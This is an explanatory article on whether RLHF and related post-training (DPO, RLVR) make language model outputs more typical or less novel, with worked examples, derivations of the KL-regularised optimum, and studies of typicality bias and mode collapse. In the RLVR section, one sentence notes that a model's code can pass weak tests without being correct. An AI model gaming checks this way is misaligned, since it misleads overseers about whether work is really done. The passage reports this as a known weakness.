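# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and novelty in language model outputs

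## What is RLHF, and what would make an output generic, abstract or novel?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Raters compare answers, a scoring model learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and the AI system then learns to give answers that score well. Developers use RLHF, along with several newer methods, to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions. Most people first saw the result in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

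The idea predates chatbots. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), by Stiennon and colleagues, applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied it to nearly every kind of written instruction to produce InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

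It is hard to tell whether such training makes a model's answers more generic, because "generic" and "novel" each have several senses. Answers can be novel in one sense and generic in another, and each sense needs its own kind of evidence.

### Likely text and typical text

*Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) defines a language model as a probability distribution over all strings of text. In practice, the model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A separate procedure then picks an answer, either by searching for the most likely one or by drawing one at random according to the probabilities.

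These procedures give very different results. Meister and colleagues use the example of a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 11 million times more likely than any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But you wouldn't expect to see all heads, because its probability is only about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, whereas there are so many sequences with exactly 60 heads that one of them comes up about 8% of the time.

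Language has the same gap. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, an opening about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Searching for high-probability text produced the name of a Mexican university over and over, while plain random sampling produced incoherent prose about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros". So a model's "usual answer" has to mean the kind of answer that takes up most of the probability, such as all the stories that share one plot, rather than the single most likely string.

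Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly the random draw favours likely tokens. Suppose a model naming a bear gives Bruno a probability of 60%, Barney 30% and Otto 10%. At temperature 1, the draw uses those probabilities. At 0.5 they become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 they become 47%, 33% and 19%. Near zero, the model almost always picks Bruno.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one option is certain and 2 bits when four options are equally likely. The three bear names have an entropy of 1.30 bits at temperature 1 and 0.86 bits at temperature 0.5.

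Training can change the order of the options, which a change of temperature never does. For example, training might swap the probabilities of Bruno and Otto, so that Otto gets 60%. The entropy would still be 1.30 bits, but the model's usual answer would be different. Training might instead raise Bruno to 95%, which would lower the entropy without changing the usual answer. A fall in entropy alone is therefore not evidence that a model has moved towards or away from its earlier answers.

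### One prompt through the pipeline

Ouyang and colleagues' sample prompts include a request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and goes home. This prompt is good for tracking how outputs change during training because many different stories would satisfy it.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, mostly from the internet. The resulting base model might answer the bear request with a story, but it might just as well continue with another writing exercise, since web pages that contain one exercise often contain several. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) had Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continue a sentence that began "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then continued with gambling law, plant breeders' rights and facts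 about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Both models produced the right name, so the visible difference is in the form of the answer.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a contractor writes a good bear story, and training raises the probability of each of the story's tokens in turn. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage.

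For the reward model, the SFT model generates between four and nine bear stories and a contractor ranks them. A ranking of nine stories yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model, which takes in a prompt and one answer and puts out a single number, then learns to reproduce those comparisons. The link between numbers and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests:

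P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two stories, and the probability that a rater prefers A depends only on the difference between them. That probability is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, and 88% when A leads by two. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Raters in the InstructGPT project agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

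Reinforcement learning is the last stage. The model writes a bear story, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) nudges the model towards stories that score higher. Nobody writes or ranks anything at this point; Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts with no human labels attached. What the algorithm tries to maximise, on average over prompts and answers, is

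reward − β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the reference model)

The second term is the KL penalty. If the new model makes a story 100 times as probable as the reference model did, and β is 0.05, that story loses about 0.23 points of reward. The reference model is normally the SFT model, not the base model. Because SFT has already changed the model, the new model can stay close to its reference and still be far from the base model.

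Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of GPT-3, its base model, 85% of the time. This is strong evidence that people liked the answers better, but very weak evidence about novelty, because the evaluation form covered overall quality, invented facts and harmful advice, among other things, but not originality. The reward also has no term for variety, since the reward model scores each story alone and never compares it with the other stories the language model would write. The KL penalty is the part of the objective that resists narrowing, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) lists preserving diversity as one of the penalty's purposes.

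### DPO and RLVR

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, learns from the same kind of preference pairs but needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. For a model that maximises the objective above, the reward of an answer equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between its new probability and its reference probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so that extra term cancels and training can use probabilities in place of rewards. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the other, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred story and halving that of its rival implies only a 53% preference, so a clear preference takes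 much larger shifts. DPO also needs less compute than PPO. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on the openly documented recipe behind the Tülu models, gives about 4 hours on one computing node for a DPO run and about 28 hours on two for a comparable PPO run.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name introduced by *Tulu 3*, replaces human preferences with a program that checks the model's answer. For a school mathematics problem, the program extracts the last number in the answer and compares it with the known solution. A match earns 10 points and anything else earns nothing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the absence of reward-model error as RLVR's main advantage over RLHF, and names one remaining weakness, that an answer can pass the check without being right, as when code exploits weak tests. Such a program doesn't favor familiar phrasing, but RLVR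 only works where someone can write a check, and nobody can write one for the best story about a bear and a seal. Findings about RLVR therefore do not automatically hold for RLHF.

Current models usually go through a mixture of post-training methods. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of models with open training data. Its "Think" model went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, while a separate "RL-Zero" family was trained by running RLVR directly on the base model. The feedback in RLHF does not always come from humans, either. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the preference data for the "Instruct" version of Olmo 3 included pairs that a GPT model had judged. Much of what people attribute to RLHF may therefore come from another stage of post-training.

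### Measuring variety

Output diversity is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ from one another. Difference is hard to define because answers can vary in several ways. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers to each prompt and applied four measures. The first counts distinct runs of words. The second uses a separate model to represent each answer as a point, with similar meanings close together, and takes the average distance between pairs. The third measures how much the answers contradict each other. The fourth estimates the effective number of distinct answers, which is 1 if all 16 are the same and 16 if they have nothing in common.

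The choice of measure matters because stories can differ in wording but share a plot. Suppose three of four bear stories have the same plot and the fourth has its own. Let the distance between two stories be 0 if their plots are the same and 1 if they are different. Three of the six possible pairs have distance 1, so the average distance is 0.5. If the fourth story had the same plot as the others, the average would drop to 0, even if each story were worded differently. A count of distinct phrases would not detect this drop, and Karouzos and colleagues found models that reworded the same content.

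Where answers are right or wrong, researchers often use pass@k instead: the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n answers, counting the c correct ones and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. If 50 of 200 answers are correct, pass@1 is 25% and pass@10 is about 95%. The measure can bring out abilities that a single attempt hides. On one of their problems, Codex, a GPT model with further training on public code and no reinforcement learning, had a success rate of 0.005 per attempt. At that rate 100 attempts give it a 39% chance. Across the whole test Codex solved 28.8% of problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100.

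Variety in a model's outputs affects its pass@k scores. For one of the Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 with a single attempt and 0.8 with 100, because extra attempts help little if they all repeat the same mistake. Pass@k can also distinguish two effects of training. If training raises pass@1 but doesn't change pass@k at large k, the model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, which researchers call sharpening. A rise at large k would suggest that training has added a new ability.

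### Four ways of not being generic

People who call an output non-generic may mean that it differs from the base model's usual answer, that it is absent from the training text, that people didn't know it before, or that the model's answers vary from sample to sample. This last meaning describes a set of answers, while the other three are meanings of "novel" that can apply to a single answer. Some made-up outputs show how easily one of the four can be present without the others.

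| Output | Unlike the base model's usual answer? | Varied across samples? | Absent from the training text? | Unknown to people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One odd bear story, copied from an obscure web page in the training text and given every time | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sixteen new wordings of the plot that the base model usually gives | No | In wording only | The sentences, mostly | The sentences, but not the plot |
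| The correct sum of two random 40-digit numbers | No, if the base model can add | No | Almost certainly | Yes, though anyone could work it out |
| Words drawn at a very high temperature | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and worthless |

To compare an output with the base model, researchers need that model or at least its probabilities. To check that an output is absent from the training text, they need the text, which most companies do not publish. In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) used models whose training data is open, and measured originality as the share of word sequences in an output that never occur in that data. They chose sequences of four to six words because nearly all shorter ones appear somewhere in the data and nearly all longer ones do not. The score therefore depends heavily on the length chosen. Gibberish also scores as original, while human raters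 can admire a passage without knowing that the model copied it. Padmakumar and colleagues therefore take the harmonic mean of originality and quality, which is low when either is low. An output with originality 0.9 and quality 0.1 gets 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.5.

Counting phrases cannot establish that an idea was unknown to people, because an old idea in new words will pass any phrase test. Someone has to search the literature and ask specialists. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguishes two kinds of creativity, and *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023) applies her distinction to AI. An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to whoever has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. Boden also requires a creative product to be surprising and valuable, which rules out both the 40-digit sum and the random words.

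### Abstraction and recombination

Here, "abstract" means that a model uses a rule that applies beyond the cases it learned the rule from, not that its answer is vague. For example, a model that has practised only on three-digit sums but can add 40-digit numbers has an abstract rule for addition, while a model that has memorised a table of sums does not. An abstract ability can still produce a completely predictable output, because each sum has only one right answer.

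InstructGPT is an early and ambiguous example. More than 96% of its fine-tuning data was in English, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that it sometimes followed instructions in other languages and could answer questions about code. They took this as a sign that the model had generalised instruction-following. That may be right, but they also report that GPT-3 could do these tasks with more careful prompting, so the fine-tuning may have made an existing ability easier to elicit. An experiment has to rule out that the base model already had a rule before it can show that training taught it.

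Language models could produce something new even if, as critics often object, they can only recombine what they have read. Boden's account of creativity explains why. She distinguishes three kinds, which *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) quotes. Combinational creativity "produces unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas". A proof that joins two known results from distant fields would qualify, and it could be historically new even though both results were old. Exploratory creativity finds possibilities that nobody has tried within fixed rules. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) cites move 37, a legal move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Transformational creativity changes the rules, and the same paper gives non-Euclidean geometry and Einstein's theory of relativity as examples.

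Researchers disagree about how far up this scale language models can go. *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* argued that models trained on a given distribution of text can reach combinational or exploratory creativity at most. That argument fits pretraining and SFT, where the model imitates existing text, better than it fits reinforcement learning, where the model learns from the scores of its own attempts. *Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) objects to the scale itself, arguing that Boden built it around human creators, for whom transformation is rare and slow, and that it works less well for a machine that produces work in bulk. The objection gives some reason not to use the scale to rank machines against people. It doesn't affect the point about recombination, because whether a combination of old ideas is new depends on what people already knew, not on who or what combined them.

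## Why might training on human preferences favour typical answers?

RLHF trades reward against the KL penalty. A perfectly trained model would produce the distribution of answers that best balances the two, which can be derived with a little algebra. This distribution doesn't automatically favour typical answers, and can just as well favour rare ones if they earn higher rewards. Any tendency towards typical answers must therefore come from the raters' own tastes or from the ways in which real training differs from the ideal.

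### The distribution that training aims for

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities of answer y under the new model and the reference model, and E is the average over answers drawn from the new model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the same draws, where log is the natural logarithm. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more.

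The story about the bear and the seal could have four plots. The reference model writes plot A with probability 0.50, B with 0.30, C with 0.15 and D with 0.05. The reward is 1.0 for A and B and 1.2 for C and D. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward difference of 0.2 means that raters would pick C over A about 55% of the time, so they like the rarer plots only slightly better.

If β is 0.1, a model that keeps the reference probabilities gets an average reward of 1.04 and incurs no penalty. A model that always writes plot C gets a reward of 1.2 but incurs a penalty of 0.1 × log(1/0.15), or about 0.19, which leaves 1.01. Always writing one of the best plots therefore scores lower than not training at all, and the best distribution lies somewhere between the two.

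To find it, write the reward as β × log(exp(r(y)/β)) and combine it with the logarithm in the penalty. The objective becomes

J(π) = β × log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*), where π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities in π\* add up to 1. It doesn't depend on the new model, so training can change only the KL divergence between the new model and π\*. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so π\* is the single best distribution. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives this derivation and credits several earlier papers with the result. DPO has the same optimum.

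Each optimal probability is the reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. At β = 0.1 the higher reward of C and D multiplies their probabilities by e², or about 7.4, relative to A and B. The probabilities become about 0.22 for A, 0.13 for B, 0.49 for C and 0.16 for D, and the objective rises to 1.08.

Plot C has replaced A as the model's usual answer, and the entropy has risen from 1.65 bits to 1.80. In this example, training on preferences makes the model's answers both less typical and more varied.

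### How β magnifies small differences in reward

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β)

The gap in reward is divided by β and then exponentiated, so a small β greatly increases its effect. With the same raters and preferences but a weaker penalty of β = 0.02, the same gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds by about 22,000 instead of 7.4. C now gets 75% and D 25%, while A and B share about 0.02%, and the entropy falls to 0.81 bits. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as common. At that value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one of two otherwise equally likely answers more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other.

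The same formula shows that a better but rarer answer overtakes a likelier one when β falls below the reward gap divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their reference probabilities. In the example, C overtakes A once β drops below about 0.17. D starts out ten times rarer than A, so it needs a β below about 0.09 to overtake it. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this prediction in a small simulation with 100 options. A likelier group of options had a reward of 0.75 and a rarer group had 1.0, and the formula gave a switching point of about 0.13. The optimised distribution switched from the likelier group to the rarer one between β values of 0.15 and 0.10.

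If two answers have the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model. C remains three times as likely as D whether β is 0.1 or 0.02, and A remains five-thirds as likely as B. Weakening the penalty therefore never makes a rare answer more likely relative to a common one with the same reward. This matters most for RLVR, where every correct answer usually earns the same reward. If an unusual proof and a standard proof both score 1, the unusual proof is as rare relative to the standard one at the optimum as it was before training.

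Whether this counts as mode collapse depends on what the optimum is compared with. GX-Chen and colleagues count a distribution as diverse only if all of its high-reward answers have a high probability. A reference model that gives one correct answer 15 times the probability of another isn't diverse by that definition even before training, and neither is the optimum. But compared with the reference model, the optimum hasn't narrowed the choice among correct answers. It has only moved probability away from wrong ones.

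*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It proves that the optimum gives some probability to every answer the reference model could produce, and concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is right, but the probability can be very small. At β = 0.02, plot A has a probability of about 0.0001, so a user would have to ask for roughly 9,000 stories to see it once. The guarantee has little practical value unless β is fairly large.

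### Majority preferences

Raters often disagree, and the optimum doesn't reproduce their disagreement in proportion. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) analysed the case where a share p of a population prefers one answer and the rest prefer another. In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between the two answers is the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Dividing this gap by β and taking the exponential raises the odds to the power 1/β.

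Suppose that 80% of people prefer one of two answers and that the reference model gives each with equal probability. People's preferences then favour the majority's answer by 4 to 1. At the optimum of both RLHF and DPO, the model's odds of giving that answer are 4 to 1 raised to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, they are 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, so the model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, which corresponds to a power between 10 and 100.

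Training amplifies much weaker preferences in the same way. If raters split 52 to 48 between two words that mean nearly the same, the optimal model uses the favoured word 69% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.97% of the time at β = 0.01. Slocum and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why certain words favoured by ChatGPT became far more common in academic papers after its release. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but also with the model having learned those words from example answers during SFT.

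They attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty because of how it is weighted. The penalty can be split into a bonus for entropy and a bonus for answers to which the reference model gives high probability, and a single setting, β, is the weight on both. A developer who lowers β so that the model can move away from its reference therefore also lowers the bonus for variety. Without any penalty, the optimum would put all its probability on the answers with the very highest reward. They propose giving the two parts separate weights.

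Amplifying the majority's choice is sometimes desirable. Slocum and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons in which raters disagree 37% of the time, and they note that much of this disagreement may be random error. If 80% of raters recognise the correct answer to a factual question and the rest make a mistake, a developer would be pleased with a model that is right 99.9999% of the time. But with bear stories, the same amplification discards a plot that 20% of readers like best.

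This result explains why a model might settle on one answer, but not why that answer should be a typical one. In the four-plot example, a 55% majority favours C over A, even though A is more common. RLHF would push models towards typical answers in general only if raters generally preferred them.

### Typicality bias

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that human raters favour familiar text. It draws on findings in psychology that people like things they have met before and tend to judge text as truer and better when it is easy to process. If raters share these habits, they will choose the more familiar of two equally good answers more than half the time. The paper calls this typicality bias.

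They model it by adding a term to the reward:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α × log π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the answer's actual quality, the log-probability under the base model is a proxy for how familiar the answer is, and α is how strongly familiarity influences raters. Zhang and colleagues also include a noise term, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

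Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The extra power comes from exp(α × log π_ref(y) / β), which equals π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. Whenever α is positive, γ is greater than 1, so raising probabilities to the power γ makes large ones larger relative to small ones.

The effect is easiest to see when all the answers are equally good. If A, B, C and D all had a true reward of 1.0 and raters had no typicality bias, the optimum would be the reference distribution. With the bias, and α = β = 0.1, γ is 2. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities then gives about 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01, so the most common plot becomes more common even though it is no better than the others. Sampling among the four plots at a temperature of 0.5 would have the same effect.

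If C and D keep their higher true reward, the two forces compete. At α = β = 0.1, the optimal probabilities of A, B, C and D are about 0.48, 0.17, 0.32 and 0.04, so A is again the most likely plot. The table shows how the outcome depends on α and β together.

| | A | B | C | D | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.65 |
| β = 0.1, no typicality bias | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 1.80 |
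| β = 0.02, no typicality bias | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| β = 0.1, α = 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 1.64 |
| β = 0.02, α = 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.94 | 0.001 | 0.36 |

The last row shows that typicality bias doesn't always restore the base model's most likely answer. With α fixed at 0.1, C still has the highest biased reward, at about 1.01 against 0.93 for A, and a low β puts nearly all the probability on the answer with the highest reward. For A to stay the most likely answer however low β is, α would have to exceed about 0.17. Among equally good answers, though, the bias always shifts probability towards the more typical ones. C and D are equally good, but the ratio between their probabilities grows from 3 to 1 in the reference model to 9 to 1 at β = 0.1 and 729 to 1 at β = 0.02. A user would then almost never see D, even though none of the other plots is better.

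The exponent γ assumes that the base model is also the reference model. When the reference is the SFT model, as it usually is, the optimum is proportional to π_SFT(y) × π_base(y)^(α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β). The raters' preference for familiar text then favours outputs that are likely under the base model, while the KL penalty favours outputs that are likely under the SFT model, and these may differ.

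*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that a reward model can match human preferences perfectly and still carry typicality bias, because the bias is part of the preferences. Ordinary improvements to data collection wouldn't remove the bias, since more comparisons from the same raters would only measure it more precisely.

### Do raters really prefer familiar text?

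Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. To measure how likely each answer was, they computed its average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B Base and GLM 4.5 Base. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to see whether the more likely answer in each pair tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

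More likely answers did tend to get better ratings. The estimate of α was 0.57 with the Llama model and 0.65 with the GLM model, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer that was one standard deviation more likely than its rival had odds about 1.4 to 1.5 times as high of getting the better rating. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for differences in correctness gave slightly lower estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

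The estimate of 0.57 can't go straight into the formula for γ, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer and the estimate uses the average per token. If every answer were 200 tokens long, a weight of 0.57 on the average would equal a weight of about 0.003 on the total. γ would then be about 1.03 at β = 0.1 and about 1.3 at β = 0.01. Using 0.57 directly would give γ = 6.7 at β = 0.1, which is far more sharpening. Real answers vary in length, so no single conversion works for all of them.

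The units of reward are also a problem. The estimate of α is in log-odds and is based on which of two answers got the higher mark on a rating scale. A real reward model's scale depends on its training data and on any rescaling by the developers, and β only has meaning relative to that scale. The four-plot example therefore uses an α of 0.1 only as an illustration.

Even with γ close to 1, the bias isn't trivial, because the log-probabilities of long answers can differ by a hundred or more. A lead of one standard deviation in HelpSteer corresponds to about 0.35 units of log-odds. If a reward model used the same units, that lead alone would multiply an answer's probability by about 33 at β = 0.1. The experiment gives good evidence that α is positive, but much weaker evidence about how much it would sharpen any particular model.

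A more basic worry is that α may partly measure quality rather than familiarity. Two answers can get the same mark for correctness while one is clearer, better organised or more complete, and a strong base model may well assign a higher probability to the better-written one. Raters who rewarded only good writing would then appear to be rewarding familiarity, so adjusting for correctness removes only part of the problem. A cleaner test would compare answers that differ only in familiarity, which is difficult because nobody has an independent measure of everything that raters value.

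Zhang and colleagues ran a broader but cruder test on four preference datasets, using five base models and 2,500 pairs from each dataset. The base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the other answer in about 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most of these datasets have no separate ratings for correctness, so a preference for accurate answers could account for some of the difference.

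The effect was generally stronger in larger base models. This supports typicality bias if larger models are better at recognising what readers find familiar, but it supports the rival explanation equally well if they are better at recognising good writing. One of the datasets, UltraFeedback, has labels from GPT-4 rather than people, so human readers' preference for the familiar can't directly explain a result there, although GPT-4 may have learned similar preferences.

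Some typical-looking outputs may come from examples in the training data rather than from raters' preferences. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a stock pattern in one open model's fiction, involving a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the model's post-training data. A model trained on thousands of similar stories will tend to write more of them, even if no rater ever preferred one. Readers can't distinguish such a pattern from the result of typicality bias without access to the training data or to versions of the model from before and after each training stage.

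### What real training runs do

The discussion so far describes the optimal distribution, which a real training run may not reach. One reason is that reinforcement learning only learns from answers that the model writes during training. Suppose one bear story has a reference probability of one in a million and a reward 1.5 points above all the others. At β = 0.1, the optimum would give that story about 77% of the probability. But a run that drew 1,000 stories for this prompt would miss it 99.9% of the time, and the reward model would then never score it. Real training is therefore likely to favour very rare answers less than the formula predicts, even when raters would have loved them.

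The formula also applies to only one version of the KL penalty, which measures the divergence from the new model to the reference. A developer can instead measure it from the reference to the new model, which gives the optimum a different shape. GX-Chen and colleagues note that group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that developers often use for RLVR, may in practice have been estimating the second version when its designers meant to use the first. In the four-plot example, the difference is tiny at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.02 plots A and B keep about 8% between them instead of 0.02%. The ratio of C to D is still 3 to 1, because the rule for equally rewarded answers holds for both versions.

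That rule fails if there is no KL penalty at all. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, studied training that simply maximises the average reward. They followed how the odds between two answers change as training goes on:

rate of change of log(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂

Here p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's current average. The formula includes p because the model learns more from answers it writes more often. At the start of the four-plot example, the average reward is 1.04, so C and D both have an advantage of 0.16. But C is three times as likely as D, so its update is three times as large, and each gain makes its next update larger. If training follows this equation exactly, then by the time A and B have fallen to a combined 8%, C has about 89% and D about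 3%. The ratio between these two equally good plots has risen from 3:1 to about 28:1.

Training can make a model's answers more typical even if raters have no bias towards familiar text, because it favours whichever of two equally good answers the model gave more often at the start. This applies whether the reward comes from human preferences or from checking answers.

The equation is limited because it treats each answer as having its own separate score that training can adjust. In a language model, raising the probability of one story also changes the probability of every story that resembles it. Sinha and colleagues also claim that collapse is inevitable whatever the regularisation, which is too strong. A KL penalty changes the objective to one whose optimum keeps C and D at 3 to 1. They acknowledge elsewhere that the penalty opposes the collapse and that most practical methods include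 one. The risk of collapse is greatest when the penalty is missing or very weak.

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that a weak penalty may not be enough. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce a random integer that was either 1 or 2. A program gave a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else, so this was RLVR. At the optimum, the ratio of 1s to 2s would have been the same as before training. Instead, across a range of values of β, all but one of the runs with ordinary training ended up producing a single number. Most settled on 1, which the model had favoured before training.

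The formula for the optimum doesn't predict this result, because it allows a preference for 1 to persist but not to grow until 2 disappears. The feedback loop that Sinha and colleagues describe fits the result better, since it favours whichever number is ahead. The experiment is artificial, but it shows that equally rewarded answers don't always keep their reference ratio in practice.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a similar pattern in finished models. On prompts where every option should come up equally often, more than 94% of calls produced the same option. On some prompts, the options' log-probabilities differed by more than 14, which means odds of more than a million to one.

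If the formula for the optimum fully explained a gap that large, either the reference model already had it or the options were not quite tied in reward. At β = 0.01, a reward difference of 0.14 would be enough, which corresponds to raters preferring one option about 53.5% of the time. But *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* attributes the gap to post-training aimed at following instructions, which includes SFT as well as preference training, so the result can't show that human preferences were responsible.

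Answers narrowed much less in the experiment closest to ordinary RLHF. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts and scored its answers with a separate reward model. Two standard algorithms each raised the reward from 10.9 to about 15. The average number of distinct kinds of answer per prompt fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with one algorithm and to 3.88 with the other, both changes well within the margin of error. A measure of variety in meaning fell somewhat, from 0.220 to about 0.19, while a measure of variety in wording rose from 0.41 to about 0.50.

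This run probably stopped well short of the optimum, since the formula predicts far more concentration when β is low and the rewards differ. It also used only one small model and one reward model, so the result may not hold for larger runs. Still, it shows that the formula may not describe every trained model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also finds that collapse isn't guaranteed, and that depending on the model and the dataset, outputs can even be more varied than the human answers they are meant to match.

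## Do fine-tuned models still give the base model's typical answers?

A fine-tuned model's default answer is the one it gives most often when the prompt leaves the choice open. Fine-tuning may have amplified an answer the base model already favoured, or the post-training data may have introduced a new one.

If training amplified the answer, the base model should already give it more often than any other, and fine-tuning that model in different ways should produce the same default. If the answer came from post-training data, it should be rare in the base model's outputs and change when the data change. SFT can also introduce an answer that preference training then amplifies. As the four bear plots showed, a high enough reward can make a rare answer the usual one even if the data contain no example of it.

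### Comparing models token by token

An early comparison suggested that fine-tuning changes very little. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) used fine-tuned models to answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing the most likely next token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the fine-tuned model's choice. For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, which Meta trained with SFT and RLHF, the base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Results were similar for two other pairs in which the fine-tuned model had gone through SFT only.

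The tokens that did change mostly concerned style and safety, such as "Thank", "However", "sorry" and "Remember", and most of them came early in the answer. In an answer about dogs, the base model's first choices already included "Chihuahua" and the breed's size and weight. Lin and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to write like an assistant, using knowledge it already has. In their evaluation, base models given three example answers and general instructions in the prompt matched or beat some fine-tuned versions.

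Two models can agree on nearly every token and still have different typical answers, because the base model ranks each token given the text the fine-tuned model has already written. Suppose a base model starts the bear story with the name Elias 1% of the time, but after that name would continue exactly as the fine-tuned model does. In a 200-token Elias story, the two models would agree on 99.5% of the tokens, yet the base model would write such a story only about once in 100 attempts. Comparing ranks also misses changes in probability. A token that was already the base model's first choice counts as unchanged even if its probability rises from 40% to 95%.

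Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured models' confidence by calculating the effective number of tokens they choose between at each step. Post-training cut this number by a factor of two to five in Llama models. At the start of an answer, the number sometimes fell from about 12 to 1.2. It also fell quickly in base models given a short opening in an assistant's style. They take this to mean that post-training steers models onto narrow paths that the base model already contains.

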